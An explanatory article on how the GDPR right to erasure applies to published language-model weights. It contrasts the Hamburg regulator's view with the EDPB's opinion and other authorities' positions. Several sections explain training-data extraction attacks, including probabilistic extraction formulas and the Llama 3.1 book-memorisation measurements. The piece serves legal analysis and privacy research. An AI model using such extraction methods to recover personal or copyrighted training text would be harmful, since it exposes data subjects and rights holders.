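# The right to erasure after an AI model's weights have been published

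## Model weights, public release and the right to erasure

The right to erasure, or right to be forgotten, entitles a person to demand that an organisation delete the personal data it holds about them. In the European Union it rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which took effect in 2018. An engineer can find and delete a person's record in an ordinary database, but a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such records. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, from which the model may be able to reproduce some of its training text. Some developers publish these weights, and anyone can then keep a copy. Someone who wants a statement deleted then has to have it removed from the weights and also reach the people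 who hold copies.

### What a model retains from its training

A model's weights, also called parameters, determine what it outputs. Meta's Llama 3, for example, came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The invented sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") helps explain what weights do. It comes from *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German regional regulator.

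Before a model can use the sentence, a program splits it into eight pieces, or tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and the full stop. The program then replaces each token with a number. The model uses its weights to compute, from a sequence of tokens, a probability for every token that might come next. After "gel", the token "ogen" would make "gelogen" (lied) and the token "b" would make "gelb" (yellow). Which one is more likely depends on the earlier words.

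Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the training text. For each token, the software measures the model's error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The error is zero if that probability is 1 and very large if it is near 0. Gradient descent then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and shifts the weights slightly that way. The software repeats this over enormous amounts of text, so each sentence changes a great many weights, which other sentences then change again. The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, called the contribution of each piece of data diffuse in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), and noted that researchers are still working on ways to trace it.

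Most training sentences leave only a faint trace in a model's weights, but some leave enough that the model can reproduce them, which is called memorisation. Suppose a user types "Mia Müller", the start of a training sentence with four tokens left, and the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. To use made-up numbers, if each of the four tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model completes the sentence about 66 times in 100 (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If each has a probability of 0.1, it does so once in 10,000 attempts on average. In either case, someone who opened the weights file would not find the sentence written there.

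Memorisation happens in practice. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has warned that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data. Extraction means obtaining such text from a model by querying it or examining its weights.

It is easy to misjudge what a model has memorised. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure in machine learning, stresses that a model is not equivalent to its training data. It may fail to retain a sentence from that data, and it may produce one that was never there. "Mia Müller has lied" is a short, ordinary sentence in German, so a model could put it together by chance. Finding the sentence in the training data therefore does not prove that the weights retain it, and neither does seeing the model produce it once.

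### Hosted models and published weights

Most people use a model through a company's website or app, where the model is one component among several. The Hamburg Commissioner lists a user interface and input and output filters among the others, and the system may also add material from a database or a web search before passing the question to the model. Neither these users nor businesses that connect their own software through a programming interface receive the weights, so the company running the service can respond to a complaint in one place. It can add an output filter that blocks the sentence about Mia and leaves the weights as they are, or it can swap in newly trained weights. Either change reaches every user at once.

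In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can download them, run them on their own hardware without the developer's filters, modify them and pass them on. A licence may forbid some of this, but it cannot physically stop a person who has the file. If the developer later publishes a corrected version, the old file still works.

Many people who download a model also train it further on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning), merge it with another model, or compress it to run on a cheaper machine. Each result is a derivative model that others can build on. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that participants in these chains typically know little about anyone more than one step away. If the original contains personal data, every derivative creates another instance of those data, held by another party, and the number of derivatives has no upper limit.

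### Four things Mia might want deleted

The Hamburg regulator's example gives only a name and a sentence. Suppose also that the sentence is false and appeared on a web page, and that a developer copied the page into its training data, trained a language model and published the weights. Mia finds out and wants the sentence removed, which could mean four different deletions.

The web page belongs to whoever runs the site. Taking it down stops new readers from seeing the statement there and keeps the statement out of datasets that developers later collect from that site, but it doesn't change datasets they have already collected.

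**The training record** is the developer's stored copy of the page. Deleting it is like deleting a record from any other large dataset, and a model later trained on the cleaned dataset will not learn the statement from that copy. But the deletion does not change the existing model's weights, so that model keeps whatever it learned from the page.

**The developer's weights** need to be changed separately. The developer can retrain the model without the record or try machine unlearning, a family of methods for altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data.

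**Copies held by others** remain even if the developer succeeds. Each holder would have to delete or replace the old file and deal with any derivatives. Mia will not know who most of the holders are, and some will be unaware that she exists.

The Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* points out that the GDPR does not define deletion. Past rulings have accepted several forms, including destroying the data, making them anonymous, and delisting, which removes an item from search results but leaves the page online. Whether any of these has a workable equivalent for model weights is a separate question.

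### Whose data, and whose duty

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information counts as personal data if it relates to a human being, the "data subject", whom someone has identified or could identify. The European Commission's *Definitions of "personal data" and "processing"* adds that the person must be living. False information counts too, so a lie about Mia is personal data just as her address is. The information also doesn't need to include a full name. Under Recital 26, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the controller or by another person, given the cost, time and available technology. Several women may be called Mia Müller, but a mention of her employer or her town could single her out.

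Information that fails this test is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it. The web page and the training record plainly pass the test if Mia is identifiable from them. The regulators disagree about weights. The Hamburg Commissioner concluded that language models store no personal data, whereas the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's supervisory authorities agree common positions, has held that some models contain personal data.

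The duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that determines the purposes and means of processing. Processing covers almost anything done with data, including storing them and making them available to others. In Mia's case, the site's operator and the developer are both controllers, and a company that downloads the model and builds a service on it may be a third. Each is responsible for its own activity. A developer outside the EU falls under the regulation if it offers goods or services to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour there. The regulation does not apply to a hobbyist who runs the model at home for purely personal purposes, because Recital 18 exempts household activity. That exemption does not extend to whoever provides the means for the activity.

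### Grounds for erasure and exceptions to it

A controller must erase personal data without undue delay if any one of the six grounds in Article 17(1) applies:

- (a) The controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or otherwise processed them.
- (b) The person withdraws the consent on which the processing relied, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- (c) The person objects under Article 21, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds. An objection to direct marketing succeeds without this weighing of interests.
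- (d) The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- (e) EU or national law obliges the controller to erase the data.
- (f) The controller collected the data while offering online services directly to a child.

Mia never gave consent, and nobody offered her a service as a child. Her best arguments are probably unlawful processing and objection. For the first she can point to Article 5(1)(d), under which controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. (She could also ask for correction alone, under Article 16.)

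Mia needs Article 21 for the second. It applies when the controller relies on a task in the public interest or on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets an organisation process data without consent unless the person's interests or rights outweigh its own. Developers that gather web pages in bulk often rely on that basis. Mia must give reasons specific to her situation, and a false accusation under her own name would seem to qualify. The developer must then stop processing her data unless it demonstrates that it has compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests or that it needs the data for legal claims. While the two sides dispute this, she can demand restriction under Article 18, which lets the developer store the data but do little else with them.

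Under Article 17(3), the right to erasure does not apply to the extent that processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research and statistics that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. Whether an exception applies depends on what each controller is doing. If the web page were a newspaper article, the publisher might be entitled to keep it online, but that alone would not entitle the developer to keep the record or the weights. A university that trained the model might have an argument under the research exception that a company selling a chatbot lacks.

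### Requests about someone the controller cannot find

A controller has one month to tell the person what it has done about a request, and may take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court. The developer of a language model may not even know whether anything in its weights concerns this Mia Müller.

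Article 11 covers controllers that do not need to identify people. They do not have to keep or acquire extra information just to answer requests. If a controller can demonstrate that it cannot identify a person, it must tell her so if possible, and the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, then do not apply unless she provides information that makes identification possible. Article 12(2) puts the burden of showing that it cannot identify her on the controller. For a language model, the information she provides might be the address of the web page or, as the CNIL suggests, a prompt that makes the model repeat the statement. To find such a prompt, Mia would in effect have to run a small extraction experiment to establish her own case. Graßhoff and colleagues worry that a broad reading of these provisions could become a loophole for controllers that do not want to look for a person's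 data.

### Data that have already spread

Two provisions cover personal data that a controller has already published or disclosed to others. Article 17(2) applies when a controller has made the data public and must now erase them. It must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers processing the data that the person has asked them to erase any links, copies or replications. Under Article 19, a controller that has erased data must notify every recipient to whom it disclosed them, unless this proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the controller must also tell her who the recipients are.

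As worded, both duties require the developer only to pass on a message, not to make sure that anyone deletes anything. A company that receives the message has to decide whether one of the grounds in Article 17(1) applies to it too, and a hobbyist covered by the household exemption can lawfully ignore it. The duty in Article 17(2) also applies only if the developer itself must erase the data. If the weights contain no personal data, or if an exception protects them, Mia cannot use Article 17(2) to make the developer notify the people who downloaded the model.

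Article 25 applies earlier, from the time the controller is planning the processing, and continues to apply during it. It requires the controller to build data protection into the design through technical and organisational measures. Those measures must, by default, prevent personal data from becoming accessible "to an indefinite number of natural persons" without the individual's intervention. Putting a file online for anyone to download looks like a clear case of such access if the file contains personal data.

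The definition of personal data may change. The European Commission has proposed an addition, quoted by Stalla-Bourdillon in *Deja vu in data protection*, under which information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states' governments, which agreed their position in October 2026, would rather keep the existing definition. The groups in the European Parliament were still far apart that month, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Until the institutions agree on a text, the 2016 wording governs Mia's request.

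### What the text leaves open

The articles do not settle whether Mia's data are in the weights, what evidence would show it, or whether the answer could differ between the developer and a stranger who has downloaded the same file. If her data are there, the next questions are whether an engineer can remove them without retraining the model and whether they stay removed once other people fine-tune the result. It is also unclear how much effort Article 17(2) demands of a developer whose downloaders are anonymous, and whether a developer can effectively withdraw a model after publishing it. Careful preparation of the training data might avoid many of these problems, but make the model somewhat less capable. Whatever data protection law requires, a developer deciding whether to publish a model with dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons, also has to consider the copies that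 other people will hold.

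## Hamburg's paper and the European Data Protection Board's opinion

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information concluded that a language model stores no personal data, so nobody can demand erasure from it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, rejects this as a general rule. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data may contain some of it, and a developer who claims otherwise has to show it.

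The Danish data protection authority had taken a similar position before Hamburg did, telling public bodies in October 2023 that an AI model as such contains no personal data. It compared a model to a statistical report. The statistician works with data about individuals, but a report that gives only aggregated conclusions is not data about any of them.

### Tokens and the relations between them

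The Hamburg argument starts with tokens. The token "ogen" in "gelogen" also ends "personenbezogen" (relating to a person), so by itself it contains no information about a woman called Mia Müller or anyone else. The Hamburg Commissioner takes the same view of the relations between tokens that a model learns. After "Mü", for instance, the token "ller" is more likely in some contexts than "he", which would make "Mühe" (effort). The Commissioner regards this as a pattern of the German language, not as information about Mia Müller. On this account, training removes the references to particular people, and the model generates its later output anew rather than looking it up like a database record.

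David Rosenthal, a lawyer at the Swiss firm VISCHER, published a ten-point reply within days. In VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), he objects that Hamburg examined the tokens and ignored the rest of the model. A model also connects tokens through many layers of computation, and the combination can hold information even if no single part does. His example is Donald Trump's date of birth. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 14 June 1946 when Rosenthal asked it directly, without the ChatGPT application, and kept giving it when he changed the wording and the randomness of the output. The date was not in the question, so it must have come from the model. He adds that a scanned CV saved as a JPEG file is also just numbers until a program turns them into an image, yet everyone accepts that the file contains personal data.

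Hamburg had already argued against a similar comparison, with encryption. An encrypted text corresponds to exactly one original, which the right key restores in full, whereas no key restores a model's whole training set. This is correct, but it doesn't settle whether a model contains personal data, which Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines as information relating to a person. If a model kept only one sentence about Mia from its training data, she would still have grounds for complaint.

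The Commissioner also wrote that nobody can adjust particular weights without putting the whole model at risk, and cited an experiment by Anthropic. Its researchers had amplified a model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the chatbot steered every conversation to the bridge. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, report an experiment that suggests otherwise. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, which completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". An editing method called MEMIT changed the answer to "Macron" without changing the model's answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower. But when they asked about the president in different words, the model still answered "Trump".

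Nolte and colleagues say this demonstrates that models store personal data and that engineers can edit them. The experiment supports the first claim for this one fact, since changing some weights changed the answer. But the fact concerns one of the most written-about people in the world. The experiment does not show whether a sentence about a private person from a single web page survives training, and Rosenthal himself thinks that most such sentences do not.

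The Danish comparison has a simpler problem, which is that nobody can type a name into a statistical report and get back a statement about that person. Nolte and colleagues point this out, as do the lawyers Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### The missing link to a person

Hamburg's legal argument rests mainly on its reading of cases from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court had found personal data in IP addresses, exam answers and the examiner's comments on them, vehicle identification numbers, and the strings of characters that record which advertising a web user has agreed to. The Hamburg Commissioner argues that each of these makes a "targeted association" with a person. An IP address connects online activity to somebody's device, and a vehicle number identifies one car and, through it, the owner. An exam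 script exists so that an examiner can judge a particular candidate. In the Commissioner's view, neither a token nor its relation to other tokens makes such an association.

Hamburg therefore sees no need to ask how easily a person could be identified, because that question, from Recital 26, arises only for information that relates to someone. If the Commissioner is right on this point, evidence of extraction hardly matters.

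Moerel and Storm reply that Hamburg considered only one of three ways in which information can relate to a person. They rely on a 2007 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. Under that opinion, information relates to someone if it is about them (content), if somebody is likely to use it to evaluate or influence them (purpose), or if its use is likely to affect their rights and interests (result). If a user asks a chatbot about Mia and it calls her a liar, the use of the weights has affected her in the third way, whatever each number in the file means by itself.

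Moerel and Storm also draw a parallel with search engines. The Court made search engines' operators responsible for the results that appear under a person's name, without asking whether the engine itself stores personal data. The parallel helps Mia if she is complaining about a hosted chatbot, but it helps less with published weights because it ties responsibility to running a service. Moerel and Storm say their conclusion would be different for a model released as open source, since whoever deploys it can add the safeguards. On that view, Mia would have to approach each business that runs the model, while the developer who published it might owe her very little.

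Rosenthal addresses the Court's cases more directly. He notes that the GDPR lists an identifier as only one way of linking information to a person, and that with a language model, the prompt can make the link. The right question reveals an association that was previously unreadable among billions of numbers.

### How hard and how lawful extraction is

Hamburg's last argument concerns experiments in which researchers have recovered training text from models. Under the Court's 2016 judgment on IP addresses, a means of identification counts only if it is legal and does not take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The Hamburg Commissioner doubts that extraction attacks qualify. They take expertise that an ordinary user lacks, and the attacker needs the training data, which developers seldom publish in full, to tell a memorised sentence from an invented one. One research team had put the cost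 of an attack at about 200 dollars. The Commissioner replies that this covered only the queries, not the experts' time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. Anyone who deliberately breaks through a developer's protections might also commit an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code.

The critics have three replies. Rosenthal's is that an ordinary question is enough to learn Trump's birthday, without any attack. *Take-Aways (AI)*, the Swiss data protection blog datenrecht.ch's commentary on the paper, compares a language model to encrypted records on a secure server. Outsiders can't easily read those records either, and an attack on them is not necessarily more likely than one on a language model, yet nobody would deny that the records are personal data. Moerel and Storm think the argument gets the GDPR backwards, because the law requires security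 measures precisely because personal data might leak, and it still applies when security is good.

Hamburg's points about cost and legality are also much weaker once the weights are public. Someone who has downloaded the file faces no filters or charges per query, and can read the probability of each token directly instead of sampling answers thousands of times. It is hard to see which protection they would be circumventing. Mia also doesn't need nine terabytes of text, because she already has the web page containing the sentence, though she would still have to rule out coincidence. How much text can be extracted from a model has to be measured, and the estimates that Nolte and colleagues cite, from 0.1 to 10 percent of the training data, vary too widely to settle the question for a particular model.

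### What Hamburg's answer means for Mia

If the weights contain no personal data, storing them on a server is not processing under the GDPR, and the rights it grants do not apply to them. In the Hamburg Commissioner's view, Mia keeps her rights over the inputs and outputs of an AI system. She could ask a company that runs a chatbot to correct or erase a false answer about her, and the developer would have to respect her rights in the training data. But neither the developer who published the weights nor anyone who passed them on would legally be disclosing her personal data.

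Nolte and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if personal data can be retrieved from a model, the model itself is personal data, and uploading, downloading, storing or fine-tuning it all count as processing. Each of those acts would then need a legal basis, whether done by a company or by a researcher sharing a model on a platform such as Hugging Face. They admit that this makes the rights of access and erasure very hard to honour. But they think Hamburg and Denmark let that difficulty influence their reading of the law, and that a duty still applies when it is inconvenient.

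Rosenthal stands between the two camps. He holds that the answer depends on who has the model and what they are likely to ask it. His test has three steps:

1. Who writes the prompts, and who sees the output?
2. Are these people reasonably likely to write a prompt that brings up personal data which were not already in the prompt, and to be able to tell whom the data concern?
3. Does the answer stay the same in substance when the prompt and the randomness setting change? If it does, the data are probably in the model. If it varies, the model is probably filling a gap.

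He tried the third step on the date of birth of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. GPT-4o seemed to have retained the month and year but made up the day. On this approach, a company that uses the same model only to summarise its own documents would hold no personal data in the weights, because nobody there would ask about Schrems. The provider of a public chatbot must expect questions about well-known people. It could assume that nobody will ask about Mia, but only until someone shows that such prompts occur.

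This position is more careful than Hamburg's, and it fits the way the Court has judged identifiability from the standpoint of those with access to the information. But it does little to help a developer who publishes weights. Rosenthal accepts that a file can be anonymous for the person who hands it over and personal data for the person who receives it, and that handing it over then discloses personal data. A developer who makes the file public has to consider every kind of recipient. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines on anonymisation address the general question of whose standpoint counts.

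### The EDPB's test for anonymity

The Irish supervisory authority asked the EDPB for an opinion in September 2024, noting that national authorities had no common position. Its first question was whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no and said that authorities must decide case by case.

If a developer fine-tunes a model on recordings of someone's voice so that it can mimic them, the model is meant to supply information about that person and cannot be anonymous. Most language models have no such purpose, but according to the EDPB, information from the training data may still remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, represented as mathematical objects. These objects may look nothing like the original data and still contain information that someone can extract.

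In paragraph 37, the EDPB addresses the step on which Hamburg's case depends. It states that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, for example in a format that only a machine can read. It adds that a model infers its output statistically, so the output may be inaccurate but still be personal data. The main question then becomes how easily someone could extract the information, a question Hamburg had treated as irrelevant.

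A model is anonymous under the opinion only if two things are both so unlikely as to be insignificant, given all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

- that someone extracts, directly from the model, personal data about people whose data trained it
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

The second condition covers a user who comes across a statement about Mia while asking about something else, so an authority does not need to find an attacker. Both conditions must hold for "any data subject". Read literally, this means that one celebrity whose details the model reliably repeats is enough to make the whole model non-anonymous. Nolte and colleagues call this a very high bar. Failing the test brings a model under the GDPR, but Mia would still face the question of whether it contains her data, because a model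 can fail because of Donald Trump and contain nothing about her.

The opinion lists objective factors for authorities to weigh in judging what is "insignificant", but sets no numerical threshold. One factor is the nature of the training data, the model and the training method, including how unusual or precise the records are. Another is the setting in which the developer releases the model, including any limits on access. Authorities should also consider what further information a person might have that would help identify someone, how much time and money they would need to get it, and what technology is available or being developed.

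A developer can support its claim that a model is anonymous with evidence from before and after training. It can show that it left out risky sources, filtered personal data from the text, or used differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the result. It can also test the model against known attacks, although passing shows resistance only to those attacks. The EDPB expects the developer to document all this. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty of accountability. The developer's duty to back up its claim is a considerable help to someone in Mia's position, who may be unable to prove what is in the weights.

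### Why publication can change the answer

In paragraph 46 of the opinion, the EDPB explains that an authority may reach different conclusions about a publicly available model and one that only a company's employees can use. An unknown number of people can access the public model, using an unknown range of methods. The means "reasonably likely to be used" are therefore wider, and authorities may ask for more testing and more resistance to attack. The same weights could count as anonymous on a company's internal server but no longer do so once the company puts them online.

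"Publicly available" also describes a hosted chatbot, and the opinion does not treat open weights as a separate category. Two other passages suggest that open weights should face the stricter assessment. The EDPB tells authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as what users see. It also notes that measures aimed at outputs may make a query less likely to bring up personal data without reducing the risk that someone with the model itself will extract it. An output filter can therefore count in favour of a hosted service, but it does little to protect personal data in published weights, which people can run without the filter.

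A licence that forbids extraction might help a little, since the opinion mentions legal safeguards as part of the context, but the developer couldn't know who ignores the licence. Any extraction method that researchers invent later can also be used on a published file. If the developer showed in 2026 that extraction was unlikely, that may no longer be true in 2029, when the copies will still be around.

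### Models trained unlawfully

The Hamburg Commissioner and the EDPB also disagree about what happens when a developer had no right to use the training data. The Hamburg paper describes a company that deploys a model built by another developer and later learns that the developer had no legal basis for training on personal data. The Commissioner thinks the company may keep using the model. In the Commissioner's view, only the developer broke the law, and nothing unlawful passes to the company because the model contains no personal data.

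Moerel and Storm doubt that a deployer could satisfy the principles of fairness and accountability with a model known to have been designed and trained unlawfully. Rosenthal rejects Hamburg's premise but partly agrees with its result. He argues that data protection law has no general rule that everything made from unlawfully obtained data is tainted, and that responsibility passes on only with the specific unlawfully processed personal data that remain in the model.

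The EDPB's approach is close to this last point, because it depends on whether the model has retained personal data. Authorities can in any case act against the original training, with measures ranging from a fine to an order to erase the dataset or, if proportionate, the model. The opinion then covers three scenarios.

In the first scenario, the model retains personal data and the developer itself goes on to use the model. If an authority orders the developer to delete the data, the developer can no longer process them in the model either. Without such an order, the authority must judge from the circumstances how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects later use. A developer that relies on legitimate interests for that later use must count the unlawful training against itself when it weighs those interests against people's rights.

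The second scenario is the important one for published weights, because a different controller deploys the model. Any business that downloads Mia's model and builds a service on it could be in this position. The EDPB holds that such a business must make sure its own processing is lawful, and that authorities should consider whether it appropriately assessed how the model was developed. The business should check where the data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check should be. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must declare that their systems comply with data protection law. An authority may take that declaration into account but need not accept it as proof.

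A business relying on legitimate interests must again take the unlawful training into account. It can cite filters or access limits that the developer built in, but only if it cannot bypass them itself. With open weights it usually can, so it can seldom make this argument. The EDPB also mentions that Article 19 may require the developer to notify the deployer of an erasure, which the developer can do only if it knows who the deployer is.

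This gives Mia a route that does not depend on such messages. If a regulator publicly finds that the developer trained its model unlawfully, every company using the weights has reason to re-examine its legal position, including companies the developer doesn't know about. Before that, a small firm may have little more than the developer's description of its data to rely on, and an authority could hardly expect the firm to reconstruct the training set.

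In the third scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but anonymises it before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, provided no personal data is involved, and the unlawful training does not affect that operation. Hamburg would reach the same result for every language model. The EDPB accepts it only if the model's anonymity has been demonstrated, not merely asserted.

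### Where the authorities stand now

The opinion guides supervisory authorities but does not rule on any particular model, so its effect depends largely on how each authority interprets it. France's regulator, the CNIL, has been the clearest. In its January 2026 guidance, it says that large language models trained on public sources generally cannot be considered anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. People's rights therefore extend to the model, although the CNIL lets developers take into account the difficulty and expense of complying.

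Germany's federal and state data protection authorities act together in the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK). Their joint guidance on AI and data protection dates from May 2024, before Hamburg's paper. That September, according to Moerel and Storm, the DSK stated in a press release that with language models too, "in the vast majority of cases", one cannot rule out the processing of personal data. This was hard to reconcile with the view of Hamburg's authority, which is a DSK member. In its December 2025 resolution *DSGVO-Reform*, the DSK saw a need for legislation on the use of personal data in developing, training and operating AI models.

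In the summer of 2025, the federal commissioner (BfDI) asked for outside views in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). The consultation started from the premise that complete anonymisation is generally not reliably possible with so much training data. It also defined memorisation broadly, to include passages that a model reproduces in substance but not word for word. Every prompt sets off a calculation involving all the information in the parameters, and the BfDI went further than the EDPB by asking whether this counts as processing those data even if the answer mentions nobody.

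Bortnikov and Gosten presented the results for the BfDI in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (January 2026). They evaluated 30 submissions, more than half from business. A sixth of respondents thought that a language model is always anonymous, which Bortnikov and Gosten noted conflicts with the EDPB's opinion. Another sixth thought that it never is, and two thirds wanted a risk-based assessment. Thirty-seven percent called the risk of extraction real or high, and 27 percent called it low.

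Respondents agreed much more about what to do when someone asks for erasure. Some 76 percent favoured measures in the surrounding system, such as output filters, or training the model to withhold the data. Only 4 percent considered machine unlearning usable. The presentation describes the system-level measures as treating symptoms, but also as the only practical option at present. These are the opinions of 30 self-selected respondents and have no legal force. The remedy most of them favoured depends on someone controlling the system. D64, a German digital policy association that responded, argued in its *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that released weights are permanently out of the developer's control and that later requests for erasure have no effect. D64 also warned that strict anonymisation could deprive language models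 of their central ability, which is to represent knowledge about the real world, and it did not conclude that developers should remove all personal data before release.

The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the EDPB's opinion does not bind its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). For anonymisation in general, the ICO uses a "motivated intruder" test. As Rosenthal describes it, the test is whether a determined person with average skills and no prior knowledge could identify people by legal means. A published model might pass this test more easily than the EDPB's, since an average intruder would not know how to examine weights. It would still fail if an ordinary question were enough to identify someone.

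Hamburg may have abandoned its view. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, another submission to the federal consultation, reports that the authority expressly gave it up at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. This account is second-hand, which Pesch attributes to two independent sources. A newsletter article from later that year, apparently by Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, is consistent with it. Fuchs (2025) discusses AI systems based on non-anonymous models as well as anonymised ones, whereas under the 2024 theses no language model would be non-anonymous. But he may only have been applying the EDPB's categories. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Orientierungshilfen-Navigator KI & Datenschutz (ONKIDA)* (2025), another state regulator's index to official guidance on AI, still referred readers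 to the theses in November 2025.

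## Memorised text in Llama 3.1 and two copyright rulings

The extraction estimates that Nolte and colleagues cite describe a model as a whole, so a novelist, or Mia Müller, can't use them to find out whether a model has kept one particular text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) investigated this for 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost completely, but that most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights contain copies of works from its training data. The London court found that an image generator's weights did not, and the Munich court found that the weights of two of the models behind ChatGPT did.

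### How to calculate the chance of extraction

The standard test for memorisation gives a model the first part of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with the rest word for word. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, point out that this gives a yes or no for a single query. A model chooses tokens partly at random, so it may fail to produce a passage on the first attempt and produce it on the fiftieth. Their alternative, probabilistic extraction, measures how likely the model is to produce the passage.

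Anyone who has the weights can calculate this without generating any text. They run the whole passage through the model once and read off the probability it gives to each actual token, given all the tokens before it. If the second part has k tokens, the probability p of the whole continuation is the product of theirs:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose the continuation is 50 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. Then p = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, and the model produces the exact text about once in 194 attempts. The chance of missing it in all of n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

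1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

About 135 attempts give an even chance of success, and about 580 give a 95 percent chance. Someone with a downloaded copy of the model could make that many with little work.

Small differences in the token probabilities change p enormously. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model would produce the passage in about 60 percent of attempts. With a probability of 0.5 per token, it would need hundreds of trillions of attempts to have an even chance of producing the passage once. Ordinary prose often has several plausible next words, so a model that gives a high probability to one exact run of 50 tokens has almost certainly memorised it.

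Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 percent, which requires a geometric average probability of about 87 percent per token. They assumed that the model picks each token from its 40 most likely candidates, so a passage with even one token outside those 40 has a p of zero.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 of them at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. The 14 models came from several developers, and all were versions that continue a text, not chatbots.

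For each book, the researchers moved a window of 100 tokens through the text, ten characters at a time. They gave the model the first 50 tokens in the window and calculated p for the other 50. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 of these windows. They then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one continuation with p above a chosen threshold. The table gives this share for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

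| Model | Book | p of at least 1% | p of at least 10% | p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

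At the 0.1 percent threshold, the share of Harry Potter in Llama 3.1 70B rises to 96.3 percent, and all of George Orwell's *1984* passes. But when the researchers drew passages at random from all of Books3, they could extract only about 0.6 percent of them from the same model. Defendants in copyright cases often cite such averages as evidence that memorisation is a rare bug, but the averages are irrelevant to Orwell's publisher because they don't measure how much of *1984* the model memorised.

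Most of the 200 books look more like *Sandman Slim*. Whichever model they tried, the researchers extracted little more than the copyright notice from David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* and Graham Greene's *The Third Man*. The developer's choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B yielded about 4 and 6 percent. Newer Llama models typically memorised more of a given book than older ones of the same size.

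A low extraction rate does not prove that the text is absent from the model. Researchers could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts helped less with some other books, and the researchers could not extract parts of them at any prompt length they tried.

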